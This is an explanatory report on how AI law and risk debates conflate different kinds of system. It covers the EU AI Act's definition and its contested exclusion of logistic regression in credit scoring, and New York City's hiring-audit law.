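# How AI Law and Risk Debates Confuse Different Kinds of AI System

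## What gets called AI, and how the kinds of system differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does things people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face, ranking job candidates, writing an essay or driving a car. Researchers have used the name since the 1950s and have never agreed on a definition. It now covers products that have little in common beyond running on computers and using data, which causes problems when people write laws or assess risks. A statute on "AI" covers spam filters as well as chatbots unless its drafters separate them. Evidence that one kind of system harms people may be irrelevant to another. Conflation means treating systems as the same when they differ in a way that matters for the rule or the argument.

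In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, imagine a world with no words for cars, buses or bicycles, only "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. The term "AI" covers at least as wide a mix. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, both American advocacy groups, list what people may mean by it: ChatGPT, the résumé scanner that Workday sells to employers, the COMPAS score that predicts reoffending, RealPage's software for setting rents, face search engines, Google Maps and the spam folder.

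There is still no settled definition of AI, partly because people want definitions for different purposes. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed experts and read policy documents. They found that researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers compared machines with human thought and behaviour. The technical definitions cover more of the software already in use, while the human comparison best fits hypothetical future machines. So a legislator who worries about today's scoring software but defines AI as machinery that thinks like a person has probably excluded that software from the bill. What people call AI also changes over time. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) cites the complaint of John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, that people stop calling something AI once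 it works.

### Five kinds of system

Suppose a company trains one large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and rents it to four customers. A recruitment firm uses it to sort job applications. A search site uses it to answer questions from the web. An app maker gives it a name and a personality and sells it as a companion. A software company connects the model to its own code and lets it write, test and change programs. Most people would call all four products AI, and many would also call them all chatbots, though at most the search tool and the companion are.

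A narrow classifier, the oldest and most common kind, does one job of sorting or scoring, such as labelling an email "spam" or "not spam" or giving a loan file a number. Its developer chose the task, gathered examples of it and measured the error rate, and so can foresee nearly everything the classifier will do, but not always what a buyer will do with the result. It harms people by getting cases wrong. As Schuett notes, software that learns from labelled examples can reproduce the prejudices in them, and its errors then affect one group more often than another.

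An automated decision tool is software that takes information about a person and produces a score, ranking or recommendation that somebody uses to decide something about them. The tool may use a narrow classifier, a language model or plain arithmetic. In Princeton Engineering's *‘AI Snake Oil’*, an interview with Narayanan and Kapoor about their book, Kapoor complained of news stories that illustrate "glorified Excel spreadsheets" with pictures of the Terminator. The employer, insurer or court that buys the tool is often better placed than its maker to foresee the consequences, because the buyer knows how the output will be used. Narayanan's example is software that predicts a patient will need 17 days in hospital, after which the insurer stops paying even if the patient still needs care. In hiring, many employers may reject the same applicant because they all use the same vendor's tool.

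A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, then refine it using narrower material and feedback on its answers. The model can take in text, images or sound and produce text, images, video or computer code. Nobody can list its uses beforehand, and the developer in the example may not know that a recruitment firm is among its customers. The harms are therefore varied too, and the report groups them into malicious use (scams, malware, help with weapons), malfunctions such as fabricated facts, and effects on society, for instance on jobs.

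Sources differ even on which systems are narrow and which are general. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as its example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 in its table of general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting where a small molecule will bind. Both descriptions are accurate, since whether AlphaFold counts as general depends on whether one compares its range of uses with all human activity or only with biochemistry. Legislators who use the word "general" have to specify which comparison they mean.

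A model also needs other parts before it becomes a product. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found the two terms badly confused. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside and anything else the builder adds. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The standing instructions that a company places before every conversation belong to the system, as does any database the software consults while it runs. Some cases are disputed, such as filters with trained parameters of their own, but the distinction is clear enough for the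 example of one model used in four systems.

"Chatbot" refers to an interface through which a person sends messages and receives replies. Today the replies usually come from a language model, though chatbots existed long before such models did. The company that writes the chatbot's instructions and chooses its audience can foresee typical uses, but users direct the conversation, and some will use it in unexpected ways. A chatbot causes harm through the person who reads a reply and believes it or acts on it. A companion chatbot sustains a social or emotional relationship with its user, and that relationship can itself be harmful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people.

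An agent plans and takes actions through tools over several steps, with limited human direction. Its inputs are a goal and the results its tools return, and its outputs are actions such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Whoever connects the tools can foresee what the agent can access or change, but not the order in which it will do so. The typical harm is a mistake that takes effect before a person can intervene.

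Some AI agents contain no language model. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to change their surroundings), complexity of goals, and generality. A Waymo driverless car gets a 4 for autonomy and a 4 for efficacy but only a 2 for generality. The 2022 version of ChatGPT, which had no tools, gets a 2 for autonomy, a 2 for efficacy and a 3 for generality. ChatGPT is more general but has less power to act, so a legislator who took generality as a sign of physical danger would worry about the wrong system. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, has more autonomy than that early ChatGPT but can affect only a game.

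### One model in four products

One system can fit several of these labels, because they describe different things. "Narrow classifier" describes how a system is built and what task it performs, "automated decision tool" what it is used for, "chatbot" its interface, and "agent" how it operates. The recruitment firm's product runs on a general-purpose model and is already an automated decision tool. If the firm adds a window in which candidates answer questions, the product is also a chatbot. If the firm then lets it send rejections and book interviews unprompted, it becomes an agent too, still running on the same model.

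| Product | What goes in | What comes out | Who can best foresee the use | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job sorting | Applications and a job description | A ranking | The recruitment firm and its clients | Qualified people lose interviews and never learn why |
| Web answers | A question and some web pages | A written answer | The search site, in outline | Readers believe something false |
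| Companion | Months of personal conversation | Replies in a steady persona | The app maker | Dependence, isolation, bad advice in a crisis |
| Coding agent | A goal, then files and error messages | Changes to working programs | The software house, which chose the tools | Damage before anyone steps in |

Training fixed the parameters, the data behind them, the computing power used and the name of the developer, so these are the same in every row. If the model learned a biased association with certain surnames, all four products contain it. If it learned enough to help write malware, the companion app contains that knowledge too, even if none of its users ever ask for it. The other properties depend on the product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and its tools. Access to outside software raises its efficacy, while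 memory lets it pursue longer-term goals.

Even a flaw in the model itself can be limited to one version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen language models as résumé screeners, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. The older pattern was a preference for white applicants, but every model from 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a gap in favour of Black applicants. The statistically significant gaps ranged from 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex. A recruitment firm that accepts a routine model upgrade may therefore reverse the direction of its discrimination without changing its own software. "Language models are biased against group X" is too coarse a claim to regulate on, even for rules that cover only language models.

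### Ways to draw a legal category

A legislator who wants to cover some of these products and exempt others has to choose a feature that distinguishes them. Schuett examines three: how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do.

Technique is the easiest to check, because a developer knows whether a system learned from labelled examples or by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). But a harmless game-playing program can also use reinforcement learning, and many risks are not specific to one method. In the running example, a rule based on technique covers either all four products or none.

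A use-based category, such as "software that screens job applicants", covers the recruitment firm but not the others. Schuett rates this the best of the three at not covering too much. Its weaknesses are that new uses keep appearing and that a general-purpose model has no particular use when its developer releases it.

Capability-based categories suit that situation better. Schuett contrasts a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of birthdays with one that can buy things, and only the second raises questions of consumer protection. But a capability alone can mislead, since an industrial robot and a vending machine both move physical objects. Lawmakers who cannot measure the capability they fear may use a proxy, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue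 that this proxy is poor and getting worse. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it used more computing power when answering.

A law can also sort AI systems by kind of output, such as scores or synthetic images, but these categories are easy to evade. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés while varying the race and gender that the names implied. The facts in the summaries stayed consistent, but the evaluative language changed with the name, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this made outcomes unstable in a way that ordinary fairness audits might miss. If a statute covers software that issues a "score" or a "ranking", a recruitment firm can avoid it by asking its model for a paragraph on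 each candidate, even though those paragraphs may be biased.

Two other methods do not describe the technology. A public authority can designate the covered services by name, as the European Commission does for the largest online platforms. Such a list is unambiguous, but it omits new services until the authority adds them. The other method is to regulate the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this for frontier models, the general-purpose models near the limit of current capability. They suggest covering developers whose annual spending on AI research or computing power passes a threshold, which would include perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. They argue that the danger comes from a developer's activities as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and its internal systems. This approach would cover the developer in the example whatever its customers did, but not the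 recruitment firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems out of their proposal.

A drafter can combine these criteria. Schuett recommends doing so and gives the example of a rule for facial recognition in law enforcement by systems that learn from labelled examples. Each added condition narrows the category, which makes the rule less likely to cover systems it shouldn't but more likely to miss systems it should cover.

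A rule is over-inclusive if it covers systems that do not pose the problem it addresses, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that do. Schuett ties both errors to legal principles, since an over-inclusive EU rule violates proportionality and an under-inclusive one fails to achieve its aim. Lawyers have long discussed these two errors, but AI adds a third that gets less attention: placing a duty on the wrong party. This happens because so many products have one company's model inside another company's system.

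Sun and colleagues describe two cases in which the distinction between model and system mattered. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy in 2023, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system but may well have left the data in the model. In the example, a rule that made the model's developer responsible for the companion's flirtatious persona would burden a company that never saw the instructions. If the recruitment firm were responsible for bias in the model's parameters, it would have to fix something it cannot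 access, though it could still test the rankings and stop using them.

### One word or several

Williams and Winters want lawmakers to stop using "AI" as a legislative category. They argue that when new technologies with unknown risks share a name with old ones whose harms are well documented, every bill leads to a debate about technological progress in general. Supporters of a modest rule on tenant screening then have to answer the charge that they are holding back a cure for cancer. None of the American "AI bills" of the 2025 session, they note, would have regulated everything called AI. They want legislators to name a technology, a setting or a harm, for example by criminalising sexual deepfakes of real people, requiring accuracy and bias tests before anyone sells an automated decision system, or barring chatbots from conducting therapy. Kerry and Mishra reach a similar view by looking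 at industrial strategy and testing. They sorted a public database of more than 20,000 tasks on which researchers compare models, and found that language was one domain among many. A program that folds proteins needs different evaluation from one that writes prose, and a policy centred on language models will tend to neglect other kinds of system.

Chatham House, the London think tank, reported in 2023 that the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law had stopped using the terms "AI" and "machine learning". Instead of writing that employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions, its staff would write that employers use software that its sellers advertise as able to label emotions from photographs and video. This wording is more honest but much longer, and a statute written this way would be easy to evade.

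The best reason to keep a broad term is that it is harder to evade. The narrower the category, the easier it is to redesign a product to fall outside it, as in the recruitment firm example. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to evade numerical thresholds too, because they will have an incentive to keep their models just below them. Broad terms also stay usable for longer. When Schuett tested existing definitions of AI against the requirements for a legal definition, they failed on over-inclusion, under-inclusion and precision, but they passed on flexibility, and some of them were decades old.

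Kerry and Mishra insist that AI covers many kinds of system, but they also report that generative tools are rapidly taking over functions that specialised systems used to perform, including fraud detection and medical imaging. If one general-purpose model ends up replacing many specialised systems, the separate terms for those systems will describe software that is no longer sold.

How far this has gone depends on the task. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared a trained classifier with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at identifying what a customer's message is asking for. On a narrow set of requests the classifier won, 95.9 per cent to 84.1. On a broad set of 150 request types the two tied, although the language model had seen no training examples. On a new app with different request types, the classifier scored zero and the language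 model about 94 per cent. Where the classifier worked, it was roughly a thousand times cheaper and faster. *LLM is Not All You Need* (2026) tested a language model without extra training on medical tables and found that it got about 42 per cent of cases right, while logistic regression, a much older statistical method, got them all right. The near-perfect scores of the older methods may partly reflect an easy dataset, according to the paper, and stronger language models have appeared since. The difference in cost is likely to outlast the difference in accuracy, and for a bank that scores millions of transactions a day, cost may be reason enough to keep the narrow system.

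*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a language model might be said to absorb a specialised model. It may match the specialised model's performance, or it may merely direct the specialised model, which still does the computation out of the user's sight. Kerry and Mishra's own description of generative AI as a front-end layer over specialised systems fits the second case. For most legal purposes, the difference hardly matters. A rejected applicant has the same complaint whether a language model ranked the applications itself or called a classifier to do it.

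That weakens absorption as an argument for a single broad term. Absorption counts against categories based on technique, which may no longer fit a product once its vendor swaps one kind of model for another, but not against a category based on use, such as "software that screens job applicants". The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Williams and Winters propose an umbrella term of their own, "automated systems", which is if anything broader than "AI". They still disagree about how much should depend on the umbrella term. Sun and colleagues, drawing on the literature about legislative drafting, suggest that a statute's definition should set only the outer boundary, in terms of what a system does, and leave detailed classes and risk levels to instruments that officials can revise without amending the law. A broad term does little harm in that role if the heavy duties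 apply only to narrower classes within it and a company can tell without a lawsuit whether its software is covered.

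## The EU definition of an AI system and its border with ordinary software

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, roughly follows the design that Sun and colleagues recommend. Article 3(1) defines what counts as an AI system, and the duties that apply to those systems depend mostly on how they are used. Software outside the definition is exempt from the Act, however it is used. This makes little difference for most software, which would be subject to no duties even if it met the definition. But it matters a lot to banks, because credit scoring is a regulated use and logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades, is a borderline case under the definition.

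### How use decides the burden

Article 5 bans a few practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which companies may sell only under strict conditions. Some of these are safety components of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, deciding who gets welfare benefits, assessing asylum claims or judging whether a person is creditworthy. Article 50 adds transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a generated image. A system can belong to two tiers. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine. General-purpose models have separate rules.

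The high-risk label is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists a provider's duties, which include managing risks, controlling data quality, writing technical documentation, keeping logs and making human oversight possible. Research for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance for one product would cost a company of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, repeats that estimate. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 7 per cent for a banned practice.

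The lower tiers impose far lighter duties. The Commission's example of a system that learns from labelled data is a spam filter, which meets the definition but is subject to no duties because spam filtering is not a listed use. A classifier of the same kind that sorts job applications is high-risk. Of the four products in the earlier example, the recruitment firm's ranking tool is therefore subject to the full set of duties, while the companion app and the search tool are mainly subject to requirements to disclose information to users.

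The high-risk duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, sixteen months after the original date, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system put on the market before the relevant date comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. A new ban, on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

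### Which words do the sorting

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that definition into seven elements, most of which do little to distinguish AI systems from ordinary software.

| Wording | How the Commission reads it | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
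| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software that computes, even quantum or biological | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people; turning typed-in data into an output is enough | Tools that a person works entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Learning during use is optional | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer coded, or that show in behaviour | Almost nothing |
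| "infers [...] how to generate outputs" | Someone built the system with machine learning or with encoded knowledge and logic | Ordinary software |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output, some of which ordinary software also produces | Little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on anything from a robot arm to a data flow | Little |

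An ordinary payroll program could arguably pass every row except the fifth. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on "infers", which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, says that inference goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. It names two families of technique. In machine learning, a system works out from data how to do its task. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, experts encode facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them.

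The Commission reads "infers how to" as referring mainly to the stage when the system is built. A scoring system whose parameters have not changed since 2015 therefore still counts as an AI system if a machine originally derived them from data. This reading follows from the text, since the Act does not require a system to learn after deployment. It weakens the case for exempting a model because it never changes in use.

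Recital 12 also excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The law blog Data Protection Report objects that this seems to contradict the inclusion of expert systems, whose rules also come from people. The Commission treats early medical expert systems as AI although doctors supplied everything in them. One defence of the distinction is that an expert system chains its rules together and may reach a conclusion that no expert wrote down, while a payroll program carries out fixed steps. But any long enough list of "if" statements starts to look like an expert system, and the Act doesn't specify how long the list must be to count as one.

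The Act's definition comes almost word for word from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which revised its own definition in 2023. The Commission's original 2021 proposal instead defined AI as software developed with any technique on an attached list. The list had three headings: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation. That version clearly covered logistic regression, but critics objected that it also covered a large part of all software. The final Act moved the techniques into the recital and dropped the statistical heading, which suggests that legislators wanted to exclude plain statistics. But logistic regression appears in textbooks on both statistics and machine learning, so dropping the heading did not settle whether the Act covers it.

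### The exclusion of regression

The Commission published the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission describes four groups of systems that may infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition.

Three of the groups are fairly easy to accept. Basic data processing covers database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. Classical heuristics covers chess programs that look several moves ahead and rate each position by a fixed formula. Simple prediction includes a forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average. The fourth group, in paragraph 42, consists of systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation" or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear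 or logistic regression methods". The Commission writes that all of these "fall outside the scope of the AI system definition".

Lenders had asked for this exclusion. In January 2023, the European Banking Federation and six other trade associations, including groups for savings banks and credit bureaus, published EBF's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2023), which urged legislators to protect existing credit scoring from the new law. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The exclusion appeared the next day, and Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* that the financial sector, "most notably banks", had requested it.

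The Commission accepts that these models can infer but considers that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats their long and settled use as a sign of this. It adds that when such systems adjust themselves, they do so to compute faster, without changing how they make decisions.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disputed each step within a day, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argued that Recital 12 treats learning, reasoning or modelling as enough to go beyond basic data processing, so a method that can infer already does so. It also argued that how long people have used a method doesn't change what the method does. Finally, on the council's reading, paragraph 42 never exempted credit scorers. The paragraph covers regression used to aid optimisation, such as speeding up a physics simulation, whereas a regression that decides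 who gets a benefit or a loan shapes the decision itself and stays within the Act.

The text of the guidelines supports the council. The Commission's examples in this group are weather models and satellite bandwidth, not lending. Elsewhere, the guidelines define basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, and fitting a regression to past loans is clearly learning. It matches the Commission's own description of supervised learning, in which a system learns a mapping from inputs to known answers and then applies it to new cases. But the history counts against the council. Banks lobbied and departments argued over credit scoring, and the final wording names the method banks use for it. The Commission therefore probably meant to include credit scoring in this group.

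### Two credit scorers

Suppose two banks each train a credit scorer on the same records, which show every past borrower's income, savings, length of employment and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. The two scorers are about equally accurate.

Bank A uses logistic regression. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training finds the weights that best fit the past loans. Anyone who has the weights can see how each input affects the odds of default. For example, if each missed payment adds 0.7 to z, it multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, for every applicant.

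Bank B uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Training adds several hundred small trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of their outputs. A missed payment may count heavily against someone in a new job and barely at all against someone with savings, so its effect can't be expressed as a single number.

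The two scorers look the same under the seven elements of Article 3(1). Both run on machines, produce predictions without a person steering them, and have parameters derived from labelled data. They are also used for the same purpose. The Commission, in its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, distinguishes assessing a person's creditworthiness from building a credit score that quantifies it, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that a high-risk system can do either or both. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk can be exempt, but not if they profile people, as credit scorers do.

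Bank B's scorer is therefore a high-risk AI system, subject to the full set of duties from December 2027. On the usual reading of paragraph 42, Bank A's scorer is not an AI system, so Bank A has no duties under the Act, even though its applicants face the same decision, from the same data, with about the same chance of error. If the council is right about paragraph 42, both banks have the same duties.

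The Commission also excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". If logistic regression is such a rule, and Bank B's trees predict no better, Bank B could argue that its scorer is exempt too. The Commission can hardly have intended that, because its examples are forecasts that repeat an average, but the wording allows it. The test of settled use is also unclear. Boosted trees date from the 1990s, but nobody has said how many years are enough. As Data Protection Report points out, there is no clear line between basic and advanced methods.

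If Bank B puts its trees into service before 2 December 2027, it owes no more than Bank A until it significantly changes their design. Bank A could also lose its exemption while still using regression, for example if it used a neural network to condense each applicant's transactions into a few numbers and fed those into the same formula. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 banks and insurers, accepts that regression can then be part of an AI system, since other components shape the decision. The committee would judge the whole system by whether adaptive or partly untraceable methods drive the result, which is a sensible test but not the one in Article 3(1).

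### Whether simple models deserve an exemption

The 2025 guidelines did not settle the matter for the banks. The German committee wrote in April 2026 because it saw signs that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, might be reconsidering the exclusion. A month earlier, the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's banks, had asked legislators for a firmer rule. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) proposes excluding generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, from the high-risk class when lenders use them for credit scoring. The high-risk duties would still apply where such a model is part of a more complex system.

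The central bank's argument is better than the Commission's because it concerns risk, not whether regression "really" infers. A regression has a small, stable set of parameters, and statisticians have standard tools for checking what each one does. In the central bank's view, the high-risk duties are mainly meant for complex, non-linear or self-learning systems whose workings nobody can see. Applying them to regression would cost money and reduce risk very little, especially since banking supervisors already examine these models.

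Whether that is right depends on the purpose of the high-risk class. If the purpose is to address opacity, including Bank A's scorer would make the class too broad, because the scorer is not opaque. But Annex III lists uses, and it includes credit scoring because a refusal can prevent someone from getting housing or a phone contract. A regression can do that unfairly even when it is easy to interpret. If postcode stands in for ethnic origin, the bank will be able to see the weight on postcode, but the applicant will still be refused. Data quality checks and human oversight address this kind of harm, which does not depend on the technique.

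Existing supervision also doesn't fill the gap as fully as the central bank suggests. Banking supervisors check that banks are sound, and a model can predict defaults well while treating some applicants badly. In an earlier passage of the same opinion, on sharing information, the central bank concedes that these supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the AI Act. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, protect customers of both Bank A and Bank B, so they don't explain why only Bank B should also be subject to the AI Act.

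Another argument for the exemption is that it gives lenders a reason to choose the model they can explain. That is probably a good incentive where accuracy is about equal, as in this example. It would be a worse one if lenders kept a cruder model to avoid paperwork and turned down people whom a better model would have accepted.

Insurers have run the same campaign. Annex III also covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, where regression is standard. The European actuaries' association AAE (2026) reported that the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus to keep such models out of the high-risk class. The German actuaries' association DAV (2026) argued that regression falls outside the definition altogether, because actuaries choose its structure and its parameters do not change by themselves in operation. The second reason is weak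 because, as noted above, a system need not change in operation to count as AI.

The final Omnibus did not change Annex III. On 10 July 2026, two days after it was signed, EIOPA sent the Commission another request, the *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). In its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2026) repeated that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system and referred readers to the 2025 guidelines for details. Bank A would still be relying on one sentence in a non-binding document.

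The Omnibus gave technique a minor role in the Act again by adding an annex that sorts AI systems by method, with one code for expert systems, another for machine learning on structured data, and so on. The annex is used to show which inspection bodies are competent to assess which systems. Sorting by technique is reasonable for this purpose, because an inspector who understands medical images may know little about expert systems.

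### Sorting real systems

The border with regression is probably not the main source of doubt for most companies. The earliest large attempt to sort real systems by risk, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), compared more than 100 systems that businesses use with the drafts of the Act then under negotiation. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk but could not classify the other 40 per cent, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The areas of doubt included employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

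By 2026 the appliedAI Institute for Europe could work from the final text of the AI Act. It gathered 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German startups, had a language model classify them, and had legal experts review the results. It could not classify 69 of the startups (11 per cent). Of the other 559, it rated 142 (25.4 per cent) high-risk, 147 subject to transparency duties and 270 low-risk. It found none with a banned product. The institute concluded that the Commission had been too optimistic in 2021, when it expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk.

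That comparison is weaker than it looks because the Commission's estimate concerned applications, while the institute counted startups. The institute rated each startup by its riskiest use, so a firm with one high-risk product and nine harmless ones counts as high-risk. This raises the institute's figure, as does leaving out the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk.

The 69 failures were due to missing detail or dependence on context, and rarely to the definition of AI, as one would expect with companies that advertise themselves as AI startups. A program that monitors batteries may be high-risk if it performs a safety function in an electricity grid, but the website did not say where customers would install it. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers, but can become high-risk once it uses the characteristics of individual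 employees, a change a vendor can make by adding a column to a table.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web questionnaire that leads users through the Act's tests, and 78 employees of one large industrial company used it. The first 11 worked under observation, each on a real system, such as a cybersecurity chatbot or software that looks for fights in video from trains. They often could not tell whether Article 3(1) covered their system. Only half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident about classifying a system with the tool alone. Of the 67 who later worked unobserved, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU product law required an outside inspection.

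Schnitzer and colleagues collected these data before the Commission published its guidelines. The guidelines make it clearer that machine learning counts as AI, which might have helped some of the 11. But as the researchers observe, the Commission excludes systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns without saying how limited it must be. Although the guidelines settle the question for a chatbot, an engineer using a regression still has to decide how much weight to give paragraph 42.

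## Automated decision tools in New York City and Colorado

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has applied it since July 2023. The law covers computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Logistic regression is statistical modelling, so an employer who scores job applicants with it cannot claim that the technique is exempt. Colorado's newest act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broader and covers almost any computation on personal data. The main difficulty in both places is therefore how much a decision must depend on a tool before the law applies, rather than the EU's question of what counts as AI.

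### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 regulates "automated employment decision tools". Such a tool issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Violations carry civil penalties.

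To audit a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool advances, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate. If 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, notes that the city also left much of the method to the auditor, who decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and may leave out some historical data after disclosing the choice.

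These duties are light, and employers can often avoid them altogether. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, issued rules in 2023 that defined "substantially assist or replace". An employer's use of a score counts only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement. The rules also require that a computer chose the inputs or their weights, at least in part, so the law does not cover a points formula that a manager wrote by hand.

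The weight test is easy to avoid on paper. Suppose a firm ranks candidates by a total in which the software's score counts for 40 per cent and the interview for 60. The interview has more weight, so the firm has no duties. But interviewers may give nearly everybody between 70 and 80 points, while the software's scores run from 20 to 95. The interview can then separate two of these candidates by at most 6 points (0.6 × 10), while the software can separate them by up to 30 (0.4 × 75). The software largely decides the order, although the law treats it as the minor factor. Many recruiters assign no weights and form an impression from the score and the résumé together, so nobody can show afterwards that the score counted for more than anything else.

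The department had some reason to narrow the phrase. "Substantially" has to exclude some uses of software, and if any glance at a score were enough, most large employers would need an audit for software that hardly affects whom they hire. With a test based on weights, employers can at least know in advance whether they need an audit. But each employer applies the test to itself, in private, and does not have to report the result to anyone.

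In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues measured the law's early results by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The investigators found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The missing audits do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated decision tool, and others may have used one but decided that it did not substantially assist anyone. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law, a situation the researchers called null compliance.

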